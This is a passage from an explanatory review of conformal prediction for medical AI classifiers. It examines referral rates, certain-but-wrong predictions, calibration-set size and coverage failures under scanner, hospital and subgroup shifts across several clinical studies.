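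In the second test set, 23 specialists had each graded the same 87 biopsies, so the program's uncertainty could be compared with their disagreement. The prediction sets contained 65% of the specialists' individual grades at the 67% level and 83% at the 80% level. Sets with more than one grade typically spanned two. Olsson and colleagues conclude that the program's uncertainty closely matches that of the pathologists. The averages agree, but they would also agree if the program gave wide sets to biopsies on which the specialists were unanimous and narrow sets to those that divided them. Showing that uncertainty and disagreement match would require comparing them for each biopsy.

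### New scanners and laboratories

The researchers used the next three test sets to check whether conformal prediction can warn a hospital that its images differ from the training data. For each set, they plotted the observed error rate against ε from 0 to 100%. If the guarantee holds, the curve stays on or below the diagonal. They also compared the predictions on each test set with those on the calibration set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

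The scanner experiment was the best controlled. The researchers trained a version of the system on 2,152 images, all from an Aperio scanner, then tested it on 449 slides scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. On the Aperio images, the test found no significant difference from the calibration set. On the Hamamatsu images of the same slides, the error rate exceeded ε at every level. The tissue and the pathologist's grades were identical, so the scanner must have caused the failure. The researchers also reversed the experiment by training on 4,078 Hamamatsu images.

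The guarantee also failed on biopsies from Karolinska University Hospital and from Stavanger in Norway, which used other laboratories and scanners. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar loss of coverage on lymph-node images from a new source.

Olsson and colleagues drew repeated random samples of increasing size to estimate how many biopsies the test needs to detect each change. It needed 49 for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger, which a hospital could collect in a few days. These numbers are small because the differences were very large. With 10 biopsies, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test becomes significant only if the two distributions differ by about 40 percentage points at some point. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take roughly 240 biopsies, and even a smaller gap could matter to a program that is supposed to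 be wrong once in a thousand cases.

Random samples are also more informative than the first biopsies a hospital receives. The men in the first test set had about six biopsies each, so the first 12 to arrive could come from two men. At the two hospitals, part of the difference may be due to the patients. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set, but 33% of the Karolinska set and 71% of the Stavanger set. A test that compares all predictions together would detect such a change even if the classifier worked equally well on each diagnosis. Local pathologists set the reference diagnoses at Stavanger, so some apparent errors there may be differences between their grading and Egevad's.

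If the test result is significant, the hospital should stop and recalibrate. The result does not show how many certain but wrong predictions the hospital would have acted on by then, and the article's main tables do not give those counts for any of the three sets.

### Reviewers and later work

A later study by members of the same group bears on the assumption that reviewers are always right. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry*, collected 510 slides from three sites on which the original pathologist had been unsure enough to order an extra stain. At an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, a newer classifier missed 22 of the 250 cancers. A pathologist on the research team then re-read those 22 slides, mixed with 12 others, without seeing the extra stain or the original diagnoses.

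He definitely diagnosed cancer in only four of the 22. He called one benign, one suspicious for a rarer type of cancer, and the other 16 atypical or suspicious. He would have ordered the extra stain for 20 of the 22. He and a second specialist looked at the available stained slides and agreed that most of the findings still did not meet the criteria for a definite cancer. Reviewing biopsies like these may require another laboratory test, and the "true" diagnosis that the program missed may itself be doubtful.

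Blilie and colleagues handled uncertainty with probability cutoffs instead of conformal p-values. When they recommended the extra stain for every slide with a cancer probability above 1%, the classifier missed none of the 250 cancers and would have avoided 44%, 42% and 21% of the stains at the three sites. With no misses in 250 cancers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The 1% cutoff was also the lowest of several they tried on these slides.

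Karolinska Institutet's page about Olsson's doctoral thesis (2023) lists scanner calibration, more training data and automated quality control among the group's next steps. The quality control is meant to restrict the model to data it was designed to handle. The group has also tested a newer model on old samples from routine care (*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, 2026).

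The largest follow-up is a validation on biopsies from several countries. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in advance in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. They fixed the model's design in August 2024, before the final tests, and included rare tissue and 503 slides scanned on two different machines. The planned measures are mainly sensitivity, specificity and agreement with pathologists. They mention evaluating ways to flag outliers automatically, but do not commit to conformal prediction or set a target for referrals. They plan to test the program only on its own, and leave its use alongside pathologists to a future clinical trial.

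## Results from other clinical classifiers

The Stockholm program referred 22% of ordinary biopsies. In other clinical studies, referral rates range from less than 1% to more than 70%, mostly at lower confidence levels. The studies count errors differently, so the figures below use common denominators where the published counts allow.

In 2018, Pereira and colleagues predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Higher credibility thresholds gave better results but covered fewer patients. With an accurate classifier, a minimum credibility of 0.5 would reject about half of all predictions, most of them correct. Most of the later studies instead accept a prediction when the prediction set contains only one diagnosis.

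### Levels that leave almost nobody uncertain

Multiple sclerosis often begins with a relapsing phase, in which attacks come and go, and later becomes progressive, with steadily growing disability. Doctors typically recognize the change three years late, and most drugs for the first phase do little in the second. For *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, researchers in Sweden trained a random forest to tell the two phases apart at each hospital visit, using registry data such as age and disability scores. The design is inductive. The calibration set held 5,771 visits by 720 patients, and the test set held 28,323 visits by 3,595 others. No set was empty, so every uncertain prediction contained both phases:

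| Level | Certain and right | Certain and wrong | Uncertain | Referral rate | Certain-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 26,100 | 2,073 | 150 | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 25,467 | 1,437 | 1,419 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 22,940 | 382 | 5,001 | 17.7% | 1.6% |

(The article's own table heads its columns with 18,525 and 9,798 visits, which go by each patient's final diagnosis. The entries go by the diagnosis at the time of the visit and add up to 21,388 and 6,935.)

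The researchers made 93% their main setting because it gave the most correct single-label predictions. They chose it using the test results, but with only one setting to choose and so many visits, this probably biased the figures very little. A more basic drawback is that the program refers only 150 of 28,323 visits at this setting, so it is hardly selective. Forcing a prediction at every visit would have produced between 2,073 and 2,223 errors, so the conformal step removed at most 150 errors.

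Raising the confidence level from 93% to 99% sends another 4,851 visits to reviewers, and the program would have been wrong on 1,691 (35%) of them. By the rule for borderline groups, and assuming reviewers make no mistakes, these referrals are worthwhile whenever one error is worse than about three extra reviews.

"Progressive" results were also much less reliable than "relapsing" ones. At 93%, 20.5% of "progressive" results and 2.0% of "relapsing" results were wrong. At 99%, the figures were 6.4% and 0.4%.

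A few patients account for many of the errors. At 93%, 118 patients produced 57% of the wrong "progressive" results, and 40 produced 55% of the wrong "relapsing" ones. For 98 of the 118, the program placed the change to progressive disease earlier than the registry did. The researchers suggest that it may have detected a change doctors had yet to record, which is plausible given the usual three-year delay. But for 38 of the other 40, the program placed the change later than the registry did. When a change is gradual, a program that can't detect it before doctors do will also be early for some patients and late for others. Following up the 98 patients would help to decide between these explanations.

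Some of the same researchers chose the level in the same way for normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Surgeons can treat it with a drain, but its symptoms overlap with those of Alzheimer's disease. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* describes a classifier that uses age, sex, and substances measured in spinal fluid. The classifier is transductive, which is practical with only 186 training patients and 81 test patients.

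At the chosen level of 91%, the program gave only the right diagnosis to 27 of 35 test patients with the disease, only the wrong one to two, and both diagnoses to six. (The article also gives the number of these patients as 36.) The referral rate in this group is 17%, and 2 of the 29 certain predictions (6.9%) were wrong. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for this error rate is about 1% to 23%. The program also made one certain but wrong prediction among the patients without the disease.

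The article's headline accuracy of 94% for patients with the disease matches 33 of 35 patients, if the six who received both labels are counted as correct. Only 27 of the 35 (77%) received the correct label alone.

The researchers also interpreted the double labels as a sign that a patient may have both diseases. Four of the six patients had undergone a brain biopsy, and three of those biopsies showed Alzheimer's changes. But 58 of the 80 biopsies in the whole study (73%) also showed these changes, so three out of four is about what would be expected by chance.

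### Certain predictions that are barely better

Hu and colleagues used clinical data and scans from before and after treatment to try to predict whether head and neck cancer would return at its original site in 249 patients. In each of five rounds, they trained several models on three fifths of the patients, used another fifth both to choose a model and to calibrate it, and tested it on the last fifth. Each patient's prediction set comes from one model and one calibration set, so the design is inductive conformal prediction repeated five times. The cross-conformal method would instead combine calibration results across the rounds.

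At the 95% level the program was certain about 112 patients and uncertain about 137, a referral rate of 55%. The published rates imply these counts, if the classifier's prediction matched the single label in each certain set:

| | Certain (112) | Uncertain (137) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose cancer returned | 17 (15%) | 40 (29%) |
| Correct predictions | 102 (91.1%) | 107 (78.1%) |
| Correct if the program always predicted "no recurrence" | 95 (84.8%) | 97 (70.8%) |
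| Recurrences found | 9 of 17 (53%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

The certain-error rate was 8.9% (10 of 112), and unchecked errors made up 4.0% of all patients. Accuracy was much higher in the certain group, mainly because fewer of its patients had a recurrence. The program was more accurate than always predicting "no recurrence" by about six percentage points in the certain group and seven in the uncertain group. It found the same share of recurrences in both groups. Eight of the ten certain errors were missed recurrences.

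The errors suggest that calibration was pooled across classes. Certain predictions were wrong for 14% of patients with a recurrence (8 of 57) but only 1% of the others (2 of 192). Hu and colleagues describe a single cutoff, although they call their nonconformity scores class-conditional. Full class-conditional calibration could not have produced these results, because the program could never have output "no recurrence" alone. Excluding a recurrence at ε = 5% requires at least 19 recurrences in the calibration set, and each set had only about 11 among about 50 patients.

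A simpler measure of uncertainty may have worked better. Hu and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs, averaged the predictions, and set aside the patients closest to the decision threshold. After they removed about 30% of patients this way, the share of recurrences found rose from 53% to 63%. The study had only 57 recurrences, so chance could explain this rise. Even at 63%, the program is far from clinical use. In studies that Hu and colleagues cite, clinicians using the same kind of scan found 95% to 96% of recurrences.

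Bi and colleagues studied a Canadian Parkinson's registry in which the median participant lacked 76% of the possible entries. The classifier sorted records into Parkinson's disease, a group of atypical disorders, or no disease. On its own, it classified 89% of records correctly but identified only 10% of the patients with atypical disorders.

One study used class-conditional calibration with target levels of 90% for Parkinson's disease and healthy people and 95% for the atypical group. Three repeats of five-fold cross-validation gave 10,302 predictions for 3,434 people. Under the basic rule, the average set held 1.846 labels and 13.8% of sets held all three. These figures imply that 57% of sets held two labels and 29% held one, so the referral rate was 71%. The sets missed the recorded diagnosis for 6.65% of records. The certain-error rate was therefore at most 23%, which it would reach if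 every miss were a single-label set.

A second rule combined 21 versions of the prediction, based on different models and assumptions about the missing entries. It gave 2,882 certain predictions, a referral rate of 72%, and more detailed counts:

| Only diagnosis in the set | Predictions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 2,139 | at most 154 (7%) |
| No disease | 445 | 24 (5%) |
| Atypical disorder | 298 | 180 (60%) |

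The 154 is an upper limit because the rule excluded the true label for 17 atypical and 137 healthy records, and some of those records got other sets. The overall certain-error rate is therefore between 7.1% and 12.4%. The classifier alone was wrong on 10.7% of all records, so referring nearly three quarters of the records may not have made the remaining predictions any more accurate.

The sets were more useful as shortlists. About half of them contained Parkinson's disease and the atypical group but excluded "no disease". A specialist could use such a list to decide which tests to order. The sets included the atypical label for 97% of the patients in that group. A more cautious rule, which kept every label that any of the 21 versions kept, included the recorded diagnosis about 99% of the time but gave a single label to only 287 of the 10,302 records.

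### When more information is on the way

In a microbiology laboratory, an uncertain prediction can lead to a laboratory test instead of review by a person. When bacteria infect a patient's blood, the laboratory grows them with various antibiotics to see which ones work, but the first results often cover only a few drugs. In *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level*, Inda-Díaz, Johnning and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict the missing results from the available ones and the patient's age, sex, country and date of sampling. Their data cover 1.6 million bacterial samples from 30 European countries.

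The program is inductive and class-conditional. It calibrates separately for each species, each antibiotic and each true result, "susceptible" or "resistant", using about 607,000 test results in all. The error rates on new samples were close to the chosen levels. Inda-Díaz and colleagues count empty sets as errors, so the published averages give only ranges for the referral rate and upper limits for the certain-error rate:

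| Bacterium | Level | Certain and right | Referral rate | Certain-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 95% | 78% | 17–22% | at most 6.0% |
| | 97.5% | 72% | 26–28% | at most 3.4% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 95% | 89% | 6–11% | at most 5.3% |
| | 97.5% | 85% | 13–15% | at most 2.9% |
| *P. aeruginosa* | 95% | 77% | 18–23% | at most 6.1% |
| | 97.5% | 63% | 35–37% | at most 3.8% |

The lower referral rate in each range applies if every error was a wrong single label, and the higher one if every error was an empty set.

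The most dangerous mistake is to call a resistant bacterium susceptible, because the patient may then get a drug that does not work. At the 95% level, this should happen for at most about 5% of resistant samples, but the share of "susceptible" results that are wrong depends on how common resistance is. In the data, 9% of *E. coli* samples resisted gentamicin and 57% resisted ampicillin. If 95% of susceptible samples and 5% of resistant ones are called susceptible, 0.5% of the "susceptible" results are wrong for gentamicin and 6.5% are wrong for ampicillin.

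Uncertainty also fell as results came in. At the 90% level, the share of *E. coli* predictions that were certain and right rose from 76% with four known results to 89% with eight. An uncertain prediction might therefore become certain by the next day, as more results arrive. However, the researchers simulated missing results by hiding some at random. Laboratories choose which drugs to test first, so the results missing in practice may be harder or easier to predict.

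Emergency departments also learn more about patients after the first assessment. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, predicted at triage where patients would go next, using 560,486 adult visits to three hospitals. Their classifier, a set of boosted decision trees, answered "Don't know" when it was too uncertain. They tested it on 56,000 visits:

| Confidence threshold | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
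|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The certain-error rate depends on the proportion of patients with certain predictions who had the target outcome, presumably hospital admission. At the 90% threshold, the rate would be 2.1% if one in ten had it, 4.3% if three in ten did, and 6.5% if half did.

These thresholds are probably not the confidence levels of ordinary prediction sets. At a level of 60%, the sets would exclude the true outcome for close to 40% of patients. At most 4.9% of patients could have had empty sets, so at least 35% would have had a wrong certain prediction. With a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.95, however, at most 26% could have had one. The program may instead have required a minimum confidence for each patient, in which case its "90%" is not directly comparable with the 90% of the antibiotic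 study.

### Flagged scans and disagreement among radiologists

A program whose uncertainty reflects real difficulty should flag scans on which experts disagree. Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, tested this on head CT scans from New Delhi that three senior radiologists had checked for five types of bleeding inside the skull. They left out scans on which all three radiologists saw no bleeding, and called the rest "definite" if all three agreed on every type and "challenging" otherwise.

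One program used an object detector, a network that draws boxes around suspicious areas, trained on 10,815 image slices from definite scans and calibrated on 1,546 others. The program flagged a slice if the prediction set for any area included both the presence and the absence of one type of bleeding, or included more than one type. It flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 slices from challenging scans (99.7%) and none of the 1,545 definite test slices.

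This apparent near-perfect match with the radiologists is suspect. The radiologists disagreed about whole scans, while the program flagged single slices. Three radiologists who disagree about one small bleed would probably agree about most of the other slices in the scan. A program that responds to ambiguity should therefore leave many of those slices unflagged, but this one left only 19. Gamble and colleagues also chose the program's two thresholds from 441 combinations using the same definite test slices, so the absence of false flags is not an independent result.

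The group sizes suggest another explanation, that images from one patient may have been split between groups. Gamble and colleagues write that they kept each patient's images together, but the tuning, calibration and test groups have 1,546, 1,546 and 1,545 slices, and 40, 40 and 39 cases of epidural bleeding, the rarest type listed. Groups made up of whole patients would be unlikely to match so closely, since the training patients had an average of 74 slices each.

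If the researchers split the data by slice rather than by patient, the training set contained nearby slices from the same patients as the definite test slices, while every challenging scan came from a patient who was not in the training set. The program might then have separated patients it was trained on from new ones. Running it on new patients whose scans the radiologists agreed about would test this. If it flags those scans too, its flags are weak evidence that radiologists disagree.

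The program also calibrates in an unusual way, ranking a slice's score for one type of bleeding among the scores of all calibration slices, whether or not they show that type. The class-conditional guarantee therefore does not apply.

### Rejected outputs of language models

Hospitals also use language models to turn free text into structured data, such as a list of every finding in a radiology report. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) asked how many of the extracted items a person would have to check. They gave 100 chest X-ray reports to two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick, and compared the output with physicians' annotations.

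They did not compute p-values for diagnoses. The confidence of an item was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to its pieces of text, so one doubtful piece lowers the whole score. Using half of the items, they then looked for the lowest cutoff at which at most 10% of the accepted items were wrong. The target thus applies directly to the certain-error rate. The other half of the items gave these results:

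| | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong before any rejection | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Items rejected | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Accepted items that were wrong | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| Rejected items that were right | 75% | 76% |

The last row follows from the other rows and from the reported share of correct items that each model kept. A reviewer would have found that three out of four rejected items needed no correction.

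Both models missed the 10% target, although Shrestha and Kim describe it as guaranteed. Their rule accepts a cutoff as soon as the calibration error rate falls to 10%, with no margin for chance. Learn-then-Test would have required stronger evidence and rejected more items. At a target of 5%, even this lenient rule rejected every item from both models.

The type of document mattered as much as the model. On 1,000 official drug labels, GPT-4.1 got only 2.3% of items wrong, so a single cutoff with a 5% error target accepted every item. But in the sections on use in children, 26% of items were wrong, and a separate cutoff for those sections rejected every item in them. Those sections contained less than 2% of all items but about a fifth of the errors. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the drug-label items, so these error rates also depend on its grading.

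### Why referral rates differ

The table brings the results together, with unchecked errors as a share of all cases.

| Task and design | Level or target | Referral rate | Certain-error rate | Unchecked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis visits, inductive | 93% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| | 99% | 17.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emergency triage | 90% threshold | 34.5% | about 2–7% | about 1–4% |
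| Head and neck cancer, inductive, five rounds | 95% | 55% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Hydrocephalus, transductive, patients with the disease only | 91% | 17% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Antibiotic resistance in *E. coli*, inductive | 95% | 17–22% | at most 6.0% | at most 5% |
| Parkinsonian diagnosis, inductive, basic rule | 90% or 95% by class | 71% | at most 23% | at most 6.7% |
| Parkinsonian diagnosis, inductive, combined rule | 90% or 95% by class | 72% | 7–12% | 2–3.5% |
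| Bleeding in the skull, inductive | tuned on test slices | 0% of agreed, 99.7% of disputed slices | – | – |
| Radiology report items, GPT-4.1 | 10% errors | 59.3% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Radiology report items, Llama-4-Maverick | 10% errors | 19.6% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Much of the spread follows from simple bookkeeping. Every error that the classifier would make alone ends up either among the certain predictions or among the referred cases. As long as the certain predictions match the classifier's own first choices,

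referral rate = (classifier's error rate − unchecked errors) / classifier's error rate on referred cases

The top of the fraction is the share of errors that referral has to remove. It grows when the classifier is weaker or the level stricter. The bottom shows how well the program picks out its own mistakes:

| Program | Classifier's error rate | Unchecked errors | Error rate on referred cases | Referral rate |
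|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm biopsies | 1.8% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 22% |
| Multiple sclerosis, 99% | about 7.5% | 1.3% | about 35% | 18% |
| Head and neck cancer | 16.1% | 4.0% | 22% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.8% | 5.0% | 25% | 59% |

The Stockholm classifier made few errors, but catching them meant referring many correct predictions as well. The multiple sclerosis program made far more errors, but they were concentrated among the visits it referred, so its referral rate was slightly lower than the Stockholm classifier's. The head and neck program made many errors and was poor at identifying them.

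The chosen level can greatly affect the referral rate. For multiple sclerosis, changing the level raised the rate from 0.5% to 17.7% with the same classifier and patients.

Having more possible diagnoses also raises the referral rate, because a prediction is certain only if it excludes every diagnosis but one. The Parkinson's classifier was about as accurate as the multiple sclerosis classifier (89% against roughly 92%), yet it referred 71% of cases at similar confidence levels. Most of its uncertain predictions still excluded one of the three diagnoses. The antibiotic program covers up to 20 drugs but makes a separate two-class prediction for each, so an uncertain result for one drug does not make the others uncertain.

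Small calibration sets add to the problem, especially for rare diagnoses. Each round of the Parkinson's study had about 34 atypical patients for calibration. At the 95% confidence level, the cutoff was the highest of their scores, so the program could exclude an atypical disorder only for someone who fitted that diagnosis worse than all of them. The actual level was therefore about 97%, and one unusual patient could keep the atypical label in thousands of prediction sets. In the head and neck study, the cutoff was the second-highest score among about 50 pooled patients, so two unusual patients could determine how many others the program referred.

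## Small samples, new hospitals and patient subgroups

A few unusual calibration patients can matter this much because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital uses the same set for every patient, so it needs to know how far the error rate with a single set can be from that average.

### One calibration set

Suppose a hospital fixes its classifier and calibration set, then tests the program on an unlimited number of new patients. The share whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis is the program's actual coverage. Another calibration set would give a different cutoff score and therefore a different actual coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the distribution of these values, which Vovk derived. With n calibration cases and no tied scores,

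actual coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is ε(n + 1) rounded down

A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1. The average of this one is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only that average. The lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to unusually low coverage.

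For a 90% target and 100 cases, ε(n + 1) is 10.1, so l is 10 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10). For 1,000 cases, it is Beta(901, 100). Both distributions have a mean of about 90%, but the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.9 for 1,000.

| Calibration cases | Distribution | Range of actual coverage for 95% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
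| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 69.2% to 99.7% | 19.7% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 80.8% to 96.7% | 11.2% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 83.6% to 95.1% | 5.5% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 85.6% to 93.8% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 88.1% to 91.8% | under 0.001% |

A hospital that asks for a 10% error rate and has 100 calibration cases may therefore get a program that misses the true diagnosis for 5% of patients, or for 16%, and it can't tell which from the calibration scores. Halving the spread takes about four times as many cases, and *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. Class-conditional calibration uses only the cases with a given diagnosis to calibrate predictions for that diagnosis. If 50 of 1,000 calibration patients have a disease, coverage for patients with that disease varies as shown in the row for 50 cases.

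The distribution assumes that patients are independent draws from one population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that tied scores can only shift the distribution upwards.

A hospital can measure its own coverage on local test patients, but the test sample adds random variation to that from the calibration sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the combined distribution. With 100 calibration and 100 test patients, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 points instead of 3.0, so a measured coverage of 84% would not be unusual even if nothing were wrong.

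### The finite-sample critique

The conformal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which developers often present as an advantage. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this is misleading in medicine. The guarantee applies to a hospital that recalibrates on new patients before each round of predictions, but real hospitals calibrate once or rarely. They fear that inexperienced users will trust a calibration set that is far too small.

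They tested this on images of nine types of colon tissue, two of them associated with cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 images from one part and used the other to measure the coverage that each set produced. Average coverage was above the 90% target at every size, as the theory requires. But 19% of the sets with ten images gave coverage below 85%, and such shortfalls disappeared only at 200 images.

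The 19% follows from the theory and has little to do with colon tissue. With ten cases, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. Any classifier without tied scores would give about the same result. The experiment is a useful warning about how people read the guarantee, but it is not evidence of a new failure.

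Defenders can reply that a hospital may choose a stricter cutoff. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the Beta distribution to find the least strict cutoff at which one fixed two-class program meets its target with a chosen probability. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar guarantee for engineering models, whose designers may have little data for one region of an aircraft.

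Such a guarantee makes the prediction sets larger, especially when the sample is small. With 100 cases and a 90% target, the standard cutoff is the 91st smallest score. To be 95% sure that actual coverage is at least 90%, the hospital must use the 96th, which raises average coverage to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the cutoff moves from the 901st score to the 916th, and average coverage rises only to 91.5%. With fewer than 29 cases, even the highest score is too low a cutoff, so the program would have to list every diagnosis for every patient.

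Zwart adds a second step after calibration, in which the hospital uses a separate audit set to count how often each kind of prediction set occurs with each true diagnosis. The hospital can then use these counts to calculate the certain-error rate and the referral rate for the program it will actually run.

Kladny and colleagues accept much of this. They exempt Learn-then-Test and related methods from their criticism, and they cite Vovk's guarantee for a single calibration set, though they consider it informative only for very large sets. At the standard cutoff for 90% coverage, a hospital can be 95% sure of at least 74% coverage with 10 labelled cases, 83% with 50, 86% with 200 and 88% with 1,000. The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on how many labelled cases hospitals can collect. A few hundred is realistic for a common diagnosis, but the critique is right about rare diagnoses,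 for which there may be only ten cases.

### Why a hospital can be certain and wrong

A larger calibration set does not help if the new patients come from a different source. The program still compares their scores with the calibration scores, and the calculation does not test whether the comparison is valid.

The twenty calibration cases in the worked example gave a cutoff of 0.71 at ε = 10%. On the old scanner, a benign biopsy gets a probability of 0.30 for "malignant". It scores 0.30 under "benign" and 0.70 under "malignant", both below the cutoff, so the prediction is uncertain. The set contains both diagnoses, and a pathologist reviews the case. A new scanner produces darker images, and the same tissue now gets a probability of 0.80 for "malignant". Its score under "benign" is 0.80, which is above the cutoff, so the program outputs {malignant}, a certain but wrong prediction.

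A change in disease prevalence can break the guarantee even when the images stay the same. In the earlier example of pooled calibration, the sets included the true diagnosis for 97.4% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. With 5% of patients sick, overall coverage was 95%. At a hospital where 20% are sick, it would be 88%, even though coverage within each group would be unchanged.

The mix of patients within a diagnosis can also change. A screening clinic sees smaller, earlier tumors than a specialist center, so its cancers may fit the label "malignant" less well than those in a calibration set from the specialist center. Class-conditional calibration protects against a change in disease frequency but not against a change in the mix of patients within a diagnosis.

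### The 2025 pitfalls experiments

Hendrik Mehrtens and two colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center tested such changes in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They used photographs of seven skin conditions and small image patches from 50 lymph-node slides from five clinics. They trained five networks on each dataset, and these classified 78% of the skin images and 98% of the patches correctly. They calibrated on 500 skin images and 1,000 patches. Their nonconformity score was the sum of the predicted probabilities, from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one.

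Coverage matched the target on new images from the same sources in both datasets. It fell short on patches from two clinics not represented in the training data, and also on patches from the original sources when the researchers resampled them to change the proportions of tumor and normal tissue. Coverage returned to the target after they recalibrated on 1,000 patches from the two new clinics.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The fifty slides came from five clinics, an average of ten per clinic, so the 1,000 new calibration patches probably came from about 20 slides. If the test patches came from the same slides, the result shows only that recalibration works for patients in the calibration set, whereas a hospital needs it to work for new patients. The curves are also averages over five networks with ten calibration sets each, so they don't show the variation that concerns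 Kladny and colleagues.

Mehrtens and colleagues also object to using prediction sets to select accurate predictions, citing the Stockholm prostate study as an example. They argue that a coverage target does not control how often single-diagnosis sets are right. A two-class program with 90% coverage might give 80% of patients a correct single diagnosis, 10% a wrong single diagnosis and 10% both diagnoses. Another program with the same coverage might give 90% of patients both diagnoses and 10% a wrong single diagnosis. The certain-error rate is 11% for the first program and 100% for the second.

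In their skin experiment, single-diagnosis sets contained the true label more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's probabilities, which would have identified the reliable predictions without a conformal step. They recommend choosing a minimum probability above which, with high confidence, accuracy reaches a stated level. This method is a form of Learn-then-Test and also needs a lot of data. On the lymph-node patches, it needed far more than 1,000 calibration patches to guarantee any further gain in accuracy beyond a rejection rate of 40%.

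The objection is correct about the guarantee, as the certain-error formula showed, but it does not rule out the single-diagnosis rule. A hospital can measure any rule's certain-error rate on validation patients, whether the rule uses p-values or raw probabilities. Jessica Hullman makes a related complaint that sceptical papers often judge all conformal methods by the simplest version and overlook those that calibrate by class or group.

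### Recalibration, weighting and monitoring

**Local recalibration** replaces the old calibration cases with recent ones from the new hospital. It requires correct diagnoses for enough local patients and assumes that future patients will resemble them, so it may have to be repeated after the next scanner update. It does not change the classifier. If the classifier reads the new images badly, the program can reach 90% coverage only by listing several diagnoses more often, which increases referrals. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that many labelled cases should use them to improve the classifier instead.

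**Weighting** keeps the old cases but counts some more heavily than others. Suppose half of 1,000 calibration patients have a disease that affects 10% of patients at the new hospital. Each healthy case gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each sick case gets 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The hospital must know its own disease frequency, perhaps from past records, and must assume that patients with the disease look the same in both places. The uneven weights also reduce precision to about that of 610 equally weighted cases.

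A hospital can also weight the old data by patients' characteristics, such as age. It must then assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk of disease in both places, and that the old data include some patients of every kind it treats. A new scanner may violate the second assumption completely, because no old image looks like a new one. Hullman warns against presenting any of these methods as free of assumptions. Even the most general method she knows requires the user to specify in advance which kinds of change it should withstand.

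**Monitoring** can detect a change but does not correct it. The prostate study compared the distribution of new predictions with that of earlier ones. This needs no confirmed diagnoses, but it can detect only changes that alter the distribution. Checking a sample of certain predictions against confirmed diagnoses is more direct but slow. Suppose the expected error rate is 5%. If the hospital checks 100 certain predictions and raises an alarm at ten or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. But if the true error rate has doubled to 10%, the hospital will miss the change 45% of the time.

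Monitoring can also produce too many alarms. An insurance claims analyst who commented on Hullman's post reported good coverage over long periods that included the Covid pandemic, even though separate measures of drift indicated constant change in everything. This is one person's experience with a different kind of data, but a hospital that checks many measures at once could have the same problem.

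### Skin tone, age and sex

Coverage can fall below the target for some patients even at a hospital where nothing has changed. *A Gentle Introduction* gives an extreme example, in which a program has exactly 90% coverage because it covers everyone in a group that makes up 90% of patients and nobody in the other 10%. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a milder version in which 95% of patients are white and have 92% coverage, 5% are black and have 62% coverage, and overall coverage is still about 90%. In their own skin data, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and all the other conditions.

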